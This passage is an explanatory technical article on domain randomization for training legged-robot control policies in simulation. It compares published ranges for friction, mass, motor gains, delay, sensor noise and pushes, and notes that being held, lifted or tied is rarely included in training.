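# What domain randomization covers and leaves out in training legged robot controllers

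## How walking robots are trained in simulation and why conditions are varied

Cix Liv of the robot-combat company REK said in July 2025 that a humanoid hanging from a crane had thrashed because its policy was running while its feet were off the ground (Ngo, *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, 2025). In robotics, a policy is the trained neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into joint commands, typically 50 times a second. Developers train most policies for walking robots in a physics simulator because a robot learning by trial and error falls repeatedly, and any fall can damage a real machine. No simulator exactly matches the real robot and floor, so developers randomly vary the simulated friction, masses and terrain during training and give the robot random shoves, in the hope that a policy that copes with all these versions will also cope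 with reality. This is called domain randomization. Robots with policies trained this way now walk over gravel, sand and stairs. The variations rarely include a person lifting the robot, carrying it, holding its arm or tying it up.

### The training loop

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) described a set-up that later groups still build on. They ran 4,096 simulated copies of ANYmal C, a four-legged robot, on a single graphics processor and commanded each copy to walk in a random direction at a random speed.

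Every 0.02 seconds of simulated time, the policy receives one set of readings per robot: how fast the body moves and turns, which way gravity points, the angle and speed of each joint, the policy's own previous output, and 108 measurements of the ground around the robot. Many policies don't use the ground measurements. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) trained one such policy for the Unitree Go1, a smaller four-legged robot. It takes in 48 numbers, none of which measures foot contact.

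The output is a target angle for each joint. A simple rule called a proportional-derivative controller then converts the targets into torques. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, use it on TOCABI, a humanoid 180 cm tall that weighs 100 kg. Without their scaling terms it reads

$$u = K_p\,(q^{*} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

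where $u$ is the torque, $q^{*}$ the target angle, $q$ the present angle, $\dot{q}$ the speed at which the joint is turning, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ two fixed gains. The joint behaves as if a spring pulled it toward the target and a damper slowed it down. With the gains of 20 and 0.5 that Dowdy and Chagas Vaz chose, a motionless joint 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) short of its target gets 2 newton metres. If something outside the robot holds the joint still, that torque lasts for as long as the target stays away.

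The simulator works out how the robot moves under these torques, and the program scores the result. Rudin and colleagues calculate this score, or reward, as a weighted sum of nine terms. The main one is $\exp(-\lVert e\rVert^2/0.25)$, where $e$ is the difference between commanded and actual velocity. It equals 1 for perfect tracking and falls to 0.37 when the robot's velocity is off by half a metre per second. Other terms subtract points for high torques, jerky motion and collisions, and one adds points for long steps.

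After 24 such steps, about half a second of walking, the program has 98,304 samples and pauses to update the network. The algorithm, proximal policy optimization, makes actions that earned more reward than expected more likely and limits how much each update can change the policy. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected reward. Each trial, called an episode, ends when the robot falls onto its body or after 20 seconds, and the robot then starts again. Rudin and colleagues repeated the cycle of collecting samples and updating the network 1,500 times. This took under 20 minutes and covered about 147 million steps, or 34 days of robot time.

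The network no longer changes once it is running on the physical robot. Rudin and colleagues fed it the real sensor readings and sent its outputs to the motors without any filtering or checks. The network therefore produces joint targets for any readings it receives, including readings unlike those in its training.

### How the practice arose

A policy trained in one fixed simulator tends to learn behaviors that work only in that simulator. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the remedy to 1997, when Jakobi proposed fully randomizing the parts of a simulator that have no basis in reality and slightly randomizing the parts that do.

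Modern domain randomization began in computer vision. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a table using only crude rendered images with random textures, lights and camera positions. The network was accurate to about 1.5 cm on real webcam pictures. They hypothesized that, with enough variety in simulation, the network would treat the real world as one more variation.

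In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues applied the idea to physics instead of appearance, varying 95 parameters while a simulated arm learned to push a puck to a target. The resulting policy succeeded in 89% of 28 trials on a real arm, while a policy trained without randomization failed in all 10 of its trials. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of randomization, because the successful policy also had a memory of past steps, from which it could infer the properties of the puck and table. A policy trained with randomization but without memory succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, still a large improvement for a change that needs no real-world data.

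Randomization alone was not enough for legged robots. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to trot and gallop. Trotting controllers trained in their original simulator did badly on the real robot, even when training included random shoves. Controllers worked only after the team added an accurate motor model and the real delays between sensing and acting to the simulator. Randomization then helped further, and in the best configuration the robot stayed upright to the end of all nine real runs. Controllers trained with randomization received less reward on average across the simulated tests, but their results varied less from one test to the next.

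The remaining obstacle was training time, which had ranged from 12 to 120 hours for earlier four-legged policies on rough ground. Rudin and colleagues removed this obstacle, and *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports similar training speed for humanoids.

By 2026 these methods are routine. Cha and colleagues call domain randomization the most widely adopted way of getting a policy from simulation onto hardware, and Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026), in *SHOES*, call it "a standard recipe" for legged robots. *HuMBLE* (2026) describes its use for the humanoid Atlas R1, where stiff ankle linkages led the developers to randomize joint friction as well. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to another humanoid and *PACE* (2026) to the four-legged Lite3, both with 4,096 parallel copies, as Rudin and colleagues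 did. The share of walking robots that depend on it is harder to determine. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, reviewed 232 works but warn that their selection cannot show how common anything is in the field.

### What the training maximizes

In words, training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, averaged over conditions drawn from a distribution that the developer has chosen. Peng and colleagues wrote this down for their arm, and *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) gives the general form:

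$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid \pi_\theta,\, \xi)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they define. $J(\theta)$ is the quantity to maximize. $\xi$ is one set of conditions, for example a friction of 0.8 together with a torso 1 kg too heavy, and $p(\xi)$ is the distribution the program draws it from. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. $\tau$ is the record of one episode, a sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ over $T$ steps, and $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Rudin and colleagues set it to 0.99, so at 50 steps a second, a reward one second ahead counts for about 60% as much as an immediate one.

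Because $J$ is an average, each condition counts in proportion to its probability. Failing at a condition that comes up in one episode out of ten thousand barely changes $J$. A condition that never comes up has no influence on training, so how the policy behaves there is a matter of luck.

### Three choices that fix what training covers

The probability of any particular episode shows where the developer's decisions enter:

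$$p(\tau \mid \pi_\theta, \xi) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \xi)\;\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The factor $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the policy, which training itself adjusts. The developer settles the rest, through three separate choices.

Most of the attention goes to choosing $p(\xi)$, which determines which quantities vary and how far. A quantity's randomization range is the interval from which the program draws its value. mjlab's *Domain Randomization*, a documentation page for a training framework that Tsuruhara and colleagues used, lists ready-made functions for friction, body mass, centre of mass, joint damping, motor gains, sensor bias and many other quantities. Each function changes a number in an existing model.

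Developers also choose how episodes start and end. The starting state $s_0$ comes from a reset distribution, usually of poses close to normal standing. A termination condition, such as the torso touching the ground, ends the episode early, so the policy gets little experience of states that meet that condition.

Developers also choose which events and contacts the simulator includes. This choice is part of $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \xi)$, the rule that produces the next state from the current one, and it is easy to make without noticing, by accepting what the software offers. mjlab's *Events* lists seven built-in functions. Four put the robot and its surroundings into a starting state, one assigns the terrain, one instantly changes the robot's velocity to imitate a push, and one applies random forces and torques to parts of its body. None creates a hand, a rope or a person, though users can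 write their own functions.

These choices and the policy's own behaviour determine the training distribution, meaning which conditions and robot states occur in training and how often. A real condition that never or almost never occurs in training is an unsampled condition. Conditions can be unsampled for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

### A value out of range and a missing kind of event

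Suppose foot friction varied between 0.3 and 1.2 in training, as in mjlab's example, and the robot steps onto a wet floor where friction is 0.1. The simulator can represent that floor, but training never included friction that low because the range stopped at 0.3. The developer can lower the minimum to 0.1 and train again, though the robot may then walk more cautiously.

If a person grips the robot's forearm, the grip lasts, moves with the person, and pulls harder when the robot pulls away. The push in mjlab's example is a momentary change in the body's velocity, of up to half a metre per second along each horizontal axis, applied once every one to three seconds. Making it stronger would not reproduce a grip, and neither would any value of friction or mass. The built-in random force comes closer because it can act on a single limb, but it does not respond to what the robot does. Widening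 the ranges fixes the friction problem but does not simulate a grip.

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) treat the simulator as a set of possible worlds, one for each setting of its parameters. They ask how much reward a policy trained across the whole set loses in the real world compared with the best possible policy. Under their conditions, the loss grows much more slowly than the length of the task, so the average loss per step shrinks toward zero as tasks get longer. Both this paper and *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) assume that the real world is one of the worlds in the set. Chen and colleagues also assume that the robot can get from any state to any other within a bounded time, and they prove that without this condition the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the task. A robot tied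 to a post would seem to violate both assumptions if the simulator does not model ropes.

Cha and colleagues find a similar limit from the engineering side. They show that randomizing a simulator's parameters has the same effect as adding an extra torque at each joint, with the form of that torque determined by the simulator's equations. Transfer can succeed only if the real discrepancy matches a torque that those equations can produce. Their examples of discrepancies that don't match are all internal to the robot or its feet, such as complicated gear friction and soft contacts.

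A policy can therefore handle a kind of event that was missing from training if the event affects the joints in a familiar way. Peng and colleagues stuck a packet of crisps, which no simulation had included, to the underside of their puck, and the policy succeeded in 91% of trials, compared with 89% without the packet. The packet mostly made the puck slide more easily, and training had covered a very wide range of friction. *PACE* likewise reports steady walking over height changes on a robot trained only on flat ground, but its method also estimates disturbances explicitly, so the result cannot be attributed to plain randomization alone.

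Shoes are harder to cover with randomization. Tsuruhara and colleagues put them on a Unitree Go2 whose policy had learned to walk barefoot. The real robot walked backward at about 0.10 metres per second when commanded to go 0.30. In simulation, the same policy fell in 55% of trials on average with skates, curved soles and two kinds of raised wooden sandal. Shoes change friction and mass, which developers already have ranges for, but they also change the shape of the foot, and developers have to describe those shapes before training starts. To cover a gripping hand, they would also have to model how a person pulls back.

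## What is usually randomized, with the published ranges

Most papers on walking robots vary the same ten or so quantities. These cover the friction, bounciness and shape of the ground, the mass of the robot's parts and how it is distributed, the strength and delay of the motors, sensor errors, and how hard the robot is shoved. Each represents something that developers can't measure exactly or that changes after training. The shove is the only event among properties of the robot and its surroundings, so it has to represent nearly everything that people do to the robot.

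Programs differ in when they draw new values. Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, set friction and masses once, at the start of training. Variety then comes from the number of simulated robots, about 524,000 in their largest runs (8,192 on each of 64 graphics processors). *KiRAS* (2026), a paper on the small four-legged robot Solo-8, changes the body's mass at the start of each episode. *MorFiC* (2026), also on four-legged robots, randomizes every 10 seconds, so conditions can change while the robot is walking.

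### Ground contact

The friction coefficient is the largest sideways force the ground can exert on a foot, divided by the force pressing the foot down. Nobody knows its real value in advance, because it depends on the floor, on dust and water, and on how worn the soles are. *SSR* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomizes it between 0.2 and 1.25 for the AgiBot X2, a humanoid that climbs stairs and crosses gaps using a depth camera. A robot standing on a slope begins to slide when the tangent of the slope's angle exceeds the coefficient, which happens at 11 degrees for 0.2 and at 51 degrees for 1.25.

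*JEPLO* (Yuan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) randomizes friction from 0 to 2.0 for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, fitted with a laser scanner. That range includes a wet floor with friction of 0.1 and a floor with no grip at all. Some papers separate static friction, which applies until the foot slips, from dynamic friction, which applies while it slides. *ELEVATE* (2026), which uses a Go2 with an arm mounted on it, gives 0.6 to 1.4 for static friction and 0.5 to 1.2 for dynamic friction.

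Published friction ranges are only roughly comparable. Depending on its settings, a simulator may average the friction coefficients of the foot and the ground, multiply them or take the larger, so the same range can mean different amounts of grip in two papers.

Restitution measures bounce as the speed at which two bodies separate after a collision, divided by the speed at which they met. With a restitution of 0.5, a foot that lands at 0.5 m/s leaves the ground at 0.25 m/s and rises about 3 mm, losing its grip for a moment. Real values vary with the sole and the floor. Yuan and colleagues vary restitution from 0 to 0.5, as does *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) for a humanoid, while *ELEVATE* uses a maximum of 0.15 for the Go2. Many papers don't list restitution.

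In *ViLoMan*, Tian, Hou and colleagues (2026) varied contact softness instead. They trained the Unitree G1 humanoid to walk up to doors and close them, in a simulator that models each contact as a stiff spring with a damper. They varied how quickly the spring pushes the foot out of the floor (a time constant of 0.015 to 0.03 seconds) and how strongly the damper suppresses bouncing.

### Mass and where it sits

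Randomizing body mass accounts for batteries, computers, cargo and errors in the manufacturer's model. The program adds a random amount to the mass of the torso. Yu and colleagues add between -2 and 12.5 kg, a much wider range than most. Zhang, Seo and colleagues (2026) use -1 to 3 kg in *RPL*, where they trained a G1 to walk over stairs and stepping stones while carrying things.

Weight at the end of an arm needs to be randomized separately because it has more leverage. Zeng and colleagues add up to 1 kg to the robot's hands so that the policy still works with a different hand. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ODYSSEY*, vary the gripper's mass on a four-legged robot with an arm by up to 0.2 kg to prepare it for objects of unknown weight.

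Zhang and colleagues used a force instead of a mass, applying vertical forces to the simulated hands and increasing them as training went on. In a simulated test with a 2.5 kg hand, the policy finished all ten runs in each direction on a course with a slope, stairs and stepping stones. A version trained with the same variations in friction and body mass, but without the hand forces, finished three out of ten in each direction. The test is small, but adding the missing hand forces made a large difference.

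The centre-of-mass offset moves the point at which the torso's weight acts, as a backpack or an inaccurate model would. Yu and colleagues shift this point by up to 10 cm, which is large compared with the X2's 22 cm foot, although the whole robot's centre of mass moves less because the torso is only part of its weight. Zhang and colleagues allow shifts of up to 2.5 cm forward or back and 5 cm sideways or vertically.

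Link mass is the mass of each rigid segment, such as a thigh or shin. Covers, cables and manufacturing differences make real segments slightly heavier or lighter than modeled, so researchers usually multiply each mass by a random factor. Yu and colleagues use factors between 0.9 and 1.1, while *Domain Randomizations for Training Locomotion*, a documentation page for the open-source humanoid Berkeley Humanoid Lite, gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. *ELEVATE* also scales each segment's moment of inertia, its resistance to being turned.

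### Motors and delay

Motors weaken when the battery runs down or the windings heat up, and their gears have friction that the model leaves out. The two main ways to represent this are to randomize motor strength and to randomize the controller gains. Motor strength is a factor that multiplies the final torque, which Yu and colleagues draw from 0.8 to 1.2. The gains are $K_p$ and $K_d$, the spring and damper constants. Yuan and colleagues draw $K_p$ from 21 to 39 newton metres per radian, so a joint 0.1 radians short of its target gets between 2.1 and 3.9 newton metres.

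Tian and colleagues use the widest range here, multiplying the leg and waist gains by a factor between 0.5 and 2. They draw the factor log-uniformly, so it is as likely to fall below 1 as above it, whereas a uniform draw would exceed 1 two times out of three.

Joint sensors can also have a slightly wrong zero point. Berkeley Humanoid Lite lists an offset of up to 0.02 for the default joint positions and attributes it to calibration error. Yuan and colleagues use up to 0.035 radians, or 2 degrees. With a gain in the middle of their range, an error of that size produces about 1 newton metre of unwanted torque while it lasts.

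Delay is the time between a sensor reading and the motor's response to it. The simulator reproduces it by storing the policy's recent commands and applying one that is slightly out of date. In *KiRAS* the delay is 0 to 15 milliseconds, always less than one control step. Yuan and colleagues use 0 to 20 milliseconds, as do Zhang and colleagues. Yu and colleagues allow up to two control steps, which is 40 milliseconds at 50 steps a second. *From Experts to a Generalist* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trains a G1 to reproduce recorded human movements, uses 20 to 40 milliseconds, so its policy never trains without a delay.

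### Sensor noise

At each step, the program adds small random errors to the readings the policy receives, without changing the physics. Yuan and colleagues add up to 0.2 radians per second to each rotation rate, 0.01 radians to each joint angle and 0.2 radians per second to each joint speed. Berkeley Humanoid Lite lists 2.0 for joint speed, ten times Yuan's figure, but gives no unit.

Robots that use cameras to sense the ground also need errors added to their training images. Zhang and colleagues shift and tilt the simulated cameras, delete 5% of the pixels and add depth noise with a standard deviation equal to 10% of the distance. Yuan and colleagues cover parts of each depth image with up to two random circles or rectangles.

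Yuan and colleagues also trained a second policy without these covered patches, while still varying friction, mass, delay and pushes as usual. They ran 500 simulated trials of each policy per condition on a box half a metre high. With a clear view, the standard policy climbed the box in 100% of trials and the second in 95%. When they covered the view with stripes resembling the bars of the cage around the real robot's sensor, the standard policy still succeeded in 63% of trials, but the second succeeded in under 3%. Neither policy had trained with these stripes, so the random circles and rectangles used in standard training gave partial protection against a new shape.

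In the same experiment, randomization may have hurt performance when the view was clear. Yuan and colleagues built a comparison policy that learned by reconstructing the depth images from its laser scanner. It climbed the box in only 8% of trials with a clear view, but in 15% to 34% with parts of the view covered. One explanation they offer is that clear images differed too much from the partly covered ones in training.

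### Terrain

Varied terrain represents ground that the developer can't survey beforehand. The program generates fixed shapes, usually in rows of increasing difficulty, and moves robots to harder ground as they improve, a method called a curriculum. Yu and colleagues use slopes, stairs, scattered obstacles 5 to 20 cm high, gaps 10 to 80 cm wide and platforms 5 to 40 cm high. Zhang and colleagues use slopes of up to 37 degrees, stairs with steps 5 to 27 cm high, and stepping stones up to 70 cm apart. Wang, Yang and colleagues list only flat and rough ground.

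A policy can still work when a value is slightly outside its training range. In simulation, Yu and colleagues' robot crossed 90 cm gaps and climbed 45 cm platforms, both an eighth larger than the largest in training, though the policy had trained on both types of obstacle.

Features that stay constant in training can cause more trouble. Zhang and colleagues trained on wide terrain, but the stairs in their test course were 1.2 metres wide. They kept the wide terrain and filled the sides of the training images with random noise, which forced the policy to rely on the middle of the picture. The robot then completed all ten simulated runs in each direction, compared with two forward and none backward without the noise. This worked because a narrow staircase differs from a wide one mainly at the edges of the camera image. A developer can therefore sometimes cover a missing condition by imitating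 only its effect on the sensors.

### Pushes

A push perturbation stands for a shove, a collision or a stumble. In most papers, as in mjlab's example, it is an instant change in the torso's velocity and not a force. Because the joint speeds stay the same, the entire robot suddenly moves faster in some direction. Han and Sengupta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion Control on Uneven Terrain*, apply a brief force to a simulated Unitree A1 instead, and choose it so that force multiplied by time equals the robot's mass multiplied by 0.5 metres per second. For a free body the two methods are nearly equivalent, since

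$$\int F\,dt = m\,\Delta v$$

where $F$ is the force, $m$ the robot's mass and $\Delta v$ the change in velocity. Both sides are the impulse, in newton seconds.

Push sizes and intervals vary widely. Pushes in *KiRAS* change the robot's velocity by up to 0.1 metres per second every 5 seconds. Yu and colleagues use up to 0.4 every 12 seconds, and *MorFiC* uses up to 1.0 every 15 seconds. Episodes in *MorFiC* last about 20 seconds, so a robot gets one or two pushes per episode. Most pushes are gentler than the published maximum. If the program draws uniformly between -0.4 and 0.4, half of its pushes are smaller than 0.2 in either direction.

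Some papers add a random value to the robot's current velocity, and others replace the velocity with a random value. *ELEVATE* sets it to between -0.3 and 0.3 metres per second. The velocity of a robot walking forward at 1 metre per second could therefore change abruptly by up to 1.3 metres per second, more than four times the listed maximum.

Labels can also mislead. Zeng and colleagues list a "push duration" of 1 to 3 seconds, which almost certainly means the time between pushes. Their text describes periodic changes to the robot's velocity, *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* gives the same range as its "push interval", and mjlab's example also pushes once every 1 to 3 seconds. A single push lasting that long would be much closer to a hold than anything else in these papers. Wang, Lu and colleagues describe their pushes as continuing "for a while", but they too mark them as "interval", which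 probably means that the pushes recur.

### Six published settings compared

The table sets out four humanoid and two four-legged examples. "Not listed" means that the paper's description of its randomization gives no such item.

| | Yu and colleagues, *SSR* | Zhang and colleagues, *RPL* | Zeng and colleagues | Tian and colleagues, *ViLoMan* | Yuan and colleagues, *JEPLO* | Wang, Lu and colleagues, *ODYSSEY* |
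|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | AgiBot X2, humanoid | Unitree G1, humanoid | Unitree G1, humanoid | Unitree G1, humanoid | Unitree Go2, four-legged | Four-legged, with arm |
| Ground friction | 0.2 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 1.25 | Static 0.3 to 1.6, dynamic 0.3 to 1.2 | 0.3 to 1.2 | 0 to 2.0 | 0.4 to 2.0 |
| Restitution | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Contact softness instead | 0 to 0.5 | Not listed |
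| Added torso mass | -2 to 12.5 kg | -1 to 3 kg | Not listed; hands 0 to 1 kg | Not listed | -2 to 5 kg | -5 to 5 kg; gripper 0 to 0.2 kg |
| Centre-of-mass offset | ±10 cm | ±2.5 cm forward, ±5 cm sideways and vertical | ±2.5 cm forward, ±5 cm sideways and vertical | ±3 cm | ±3 cm | Not listed |
| Link mass | × 0.9 to 1.1 | × 0.9 to 1.2 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Motor strength or gains | Strength × 0.8 to 1.2, gains × 0.9 to 1.1 | Not listed | Not listed | Gains × 0.5 to 2.0 in legs and waist, × 0.9 to 1.1 above | $K_p$ 21 to 39, $K_d$ 0.7 to 1.3 | Gains × 0.8 to 1.2 |
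| Delay | 0 to 40 ms | 0 to 20 ms | Not listed | Not listed | 0 to 20 ms | Not listed |
| Sensor errors | Depth camera | Depth camera and joint readings | Joint zero point ±0.01 rad | Joint zero point ±0.01 rad, blurred depth images | Joint angle ±0.01 rad, rotation rate ±0.2 rad/s, laser scanner | Not listed |
| Terrain | Slopes, stairs, obstacles, gaps, platforms | Slopes, stairs, stepping stones | Not listed | Not listed; doors vary | Rough ground, boxes, steps, stairs | Varied terrain |
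| Pushes | Up to 0.4 m/s every 12 s | Not listed | Up to 0.5 m/s horizontally and 0.2 m/s vertically, every 1 to 3 s | Up to 0.5 m/s horizontally and 0.2 m/s vertically, every 4 to 6 s | Up to 0.4 m/s horizontally, every 4 s | Up to 0.5 m/s horizontally, at intervals |
| Held, lifted, tied or carried | Not listed | Nowhere in the paper | Not listed | Not listed | Nowhere in the paper | Not listed |

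Where a paper gives both horizontal axes, the limits apply to each axis separately. *ODYSSEY* omits the units, but kilograms and metres per second are the natural reading. Kilograms are also the natural reading for the robot hands in Zeng and colleagues' paper. Several ranges appear in more than one paper, largely because developers build on each other's code.

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a developer may train on something that the published list omits. Zhang and colleagues' list contains no forces, but the main text describes vertical forces on the hands, which turned out to matter a great deal. A paper may also describe something as randomized when its published range allows no variation. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes surface friction as randomized but gives a static friction range of 0.8 to 0.8.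 Only the training code would show what was randomized in such cases.

None of the six papers in the table gives a range for a person's grip, a rope or a hoist, and two mention no such condition at all. One exception outside the table is *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), which trains with lasting forces on the body as well as pushes.

### A push compared with a hold

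The usual pushes are very different from a hold. For a 35 kg robot, a push that changes its velocity by 0.5 metres per second delivers an impulse of 35 × 0.5 = 17.5 newton seconds. Spread over a fifth of a second, this would be an average force of 88 newtons, which is realistic for a shove.

Suppose a person supports a third of the robot's weight for 10 seconds, perhaps to steady it on a step. The robot weighs 35 × 9.81 = 343 newtons, so the person supplies 114 newtons, for an impulse of about 1,140 newton seconds. The force is only slightly greater than in the shove, but it lasts much longer, so the impulse is 65 times that of the push. A policy can recover from a push by taking a step or two, but a hold continues after those steps. Repeated pushes don't reproduce a hold, because the program picks each direction at random and the pushes cancel out over time.

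Direction matters as well as duration. Most of the listed pushes are horizontal. Zeng and colleagues and Tian and colleagues do include vertical ones, of up to 0.2 metres per second. If the robot moves as a rigid body, an upward push at speed $v$ lifts its feet by

$$h = \frac{v^2}{2g} = \frac{0.2^2}{2 \times 9.81} \approx 0.002\ \text{m}$$

and they land again after $2v/g$, or 0.04 seconds. This is 2 mm of clearance for two control steps. A hoist holding the robot off the floor supplies the full 343 newtons for as long as it stays there.

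Of the standard quantities, mass and gravity come closest to reproducing lasting upward support. Removing 5 kg from the torso, the most that any of the six papers allows, reduces the load on the legs by 49 newtons for as long as the setting lasts. Tian and colleagues also vary gravity by up to 0.1 metres per second squared, which is at most 3.5 newtons on a 35 kg robot. Both are well below the 114 newtons from the helper in the example. Removing mass also makes the torso easier to accelerate, which a supporting hand does not do. Yu and colleagues use a wide range, but it extends towards added mass, with an upper end that adds 123 newtons, so it covers a robot carrying a heavy load rather than one that somebody is partly holding up.

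Some policies spend longer in the air during training. A jump that raises the body by 20 cm keeps the feet off the ground for 0.4 seconds, ten times as long as the upward push. Wang, Yang and colleagues sorted roughly 7,200 movement recordings into six groups, and 351 of them, about 5%, fell into the jumping group. In the final stage of training, they gave each group an equal share, so jumps made up a sixth of the material. A policy trained this way has practiced moving with no ground under its legs. But each jump ends in a landing within a fraction of a second, and nothing holds the robot up in the meantime, whereas a robot on a hoist hangs still under its own weight and does not land.

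A hold also attaches the robot to something outside it. After a push, the robot can recover in any direction, but if it is on a short rope, the step that would normally restore its balance may pull the rope tight. The doors in Tian and colleagues' training are the closest entry in the table to a fixed attachment, since their hinges resist when the robot presses on the panel. But the robot's hand only pushes against the door, and the robot can step back at any time.

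Finally, the force from a hold changes with what the robot does, whereas the program sets each push regardless of how the robot responds. Even a small force that depends on the robot's motion can make a policy trained on simpler forces fail. Zhang and colleagues ran their real G1 over the full course five times with a 2 kg load on a hook, and it failed twice. They attributed one failure to the load swinging as the robot walked, which shifted the centre of mass further than the forces in training had. The other failure was a bad foothold. A single fall is weak evidence, but the load was lighter than the 2.5 kg hand that the policy had carried without trouble in simulation, and the obvious difference is that the load on the hook could swing.

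## How developers choose the ranges

A developer usually starts with the ranges that come with the training software, corrects some of them by measuring the robot, and changes others after problems appear on the real robot. Some developers let an algorithm choose the ranges. All four methods can set how far friction or mass should vary, but only some can add a kind of event that the randomization did not already include, such as a person lifting the robot.

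### Starting from someone else's numbers

The quickest method is to copy ranges from an existing project. *TaskNPoint* (2026), which trains a humanoid to hit tennis backhands, uses the same randomization as mjlab's ready-made setup for imitating movements. The code for *MorFiC* comes mainly from open-source repositories. Copying saves weeks of work and makes papers easier to compare. The copied ranges have often already worked on a real robot, unlike a developer's own guesses.

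One set of push limits shows how widely developers copy ranges. ProtoMotions' *Domain Randomization & Sim2Sim* (2026), a guide to NVIDIA's framework for training simulated characters and robots, limits pushes to 0.5 m/s forward and sideways, 0.2 m/s vertically, 0.52 rad/s in roll and pitch, and 0.78 rad/s in yaw. Zeng and colleagues list the same six limits, as does *CrossBFM* (2026), a paper on controlling different humanoids with one policy. Tian and colleagues also use them, but push every 4 to 6 seconds instead of every 1 to 3. Another training framework, unilab, uses the same numbers as defaults for the robot's random velocity at the start of an episode.

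The numbers look copied. The two rotation limits are almost exactly 30 and 45 degrees per second, which convert to 0.524 and 0.785 rad/s. Someone probably chose round numbers in degrees, converted them, and dropped the last digit to get 0.52 and 0.78. A second developer starting from 45 degrees per second could as easily have written 0.79.

A shared mistake is even better evidence that developers copy settings from earlier work. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026), which takes its settings from an earlier paper, has the same misleading label, "push duration", as Zeng and colleagues' list, with the same range of 1 to 3 seconds.

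The numbers appear to come from *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, August 2025), an open-source method for training the Unitree G1 to reproduce human movements. *PHUMA* (2025), a paper on a dataset of humanoid movements, explicitly adopts BeyondMimic's randomization and lists all six limits. ProtoMotions describes its numbers as the settings of a BeyondMimic tracker. The BeyondMimic paper mentions random perturbations in training but gives no limits for them, so the numbers probably spread through its code. For the papers that name no source, the link to BeyondMimic is an inference, and BeyondMimic may have taken the numbers from older code.

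Some developers change only part of the set. *Push the Limit* (2026), a paper on a sprinting humanoid, doubles the horizontal limit to 1.0 m/s but keeps the vertical limit at 0.2 m/s and the yaw limit at 0.78 rad/s.

Copied ranges can fail on a different robot. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a robot that often could not walk properly after training with commonly used ranges. Copied ranges can also have a different effect in another simulator. Suppose the floor has a friction of 1.0 and the robot's friction varies from 0.3 to 1.2. According to ProtoMotions, the simulators Isaac Gym and Isaac Lab average the two values, which gives 0.65 to 1.1. MuJoCo uses the larger value, which gives 1.0 to 1.2, so training no longer includes slippery floors. ProtoMotions converts the values automatically, but a developer who copies them by hand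 has to notice the difference.

Developers who copy a list of ranges also copy its omissions. The same omissions carry over to tests. Liao and colleagues tested one of their walking policies with sudden velocity changes of up to 0.5 m/s, which is also the horizontal limit in the copied set. Such a test can't show how the robot behaves when someone holds on to it.

### Measuring the robot

Developers can measure a particular robot's properties instead of guessing them. In *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025), for example, the developers ran a first policy on the real robot, recorded the torque and speed of the knees, and estimated the motors' limits by hand. They then replayed the same commands in simulation while a search algorithm adjusted the limits until the simulated and real movements matched. They needed only one round of this process, and only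 for the knees.

A more thorough approach is to train a small "actuator network" to predict how the real motors respond to commands. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz had serious trouble getting their policy to work on the real Go1 until they added one. With the network in place, they varied friction, body mass and other quantities by only 5% to 20%. The network may be specific to the robot that supplied the data, as the static-friction paper cautions about its own network.

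*Loco-Loco-RL* (2026) varied the properties of a humanoid's joints, including maximum torque and speed, by 50% in either direction to avoid having to model the motors first. This saves work before training, but the policy has to cope with a wide range of motor properties that the real robot doesn't have.

Added mass is simple to work out from measurements. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it between -1 and 5 kg to cover the navigation equipment on the robot's back. Here is how a developer might calculate such a range for an invented robot.

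The manufacturer's model gives a mass of 35.0 kg, but the robot weighs 35.8 kg on a scale. The developer knows about this error of 0.8 kg, so the best response is to correct the model instead of randomizing the mass to cover it. Some uncertainty remains. The scale may be wrong by 0.1 kg, and covers and cables may differ by 0.4 kg between robots, so the total error $e$ is at most 0.5 kg. The payload $p$ is anywhere from nothing to a sensor and computer weighing 2.4 kg. The range for the added mass $\Delta m$ is then

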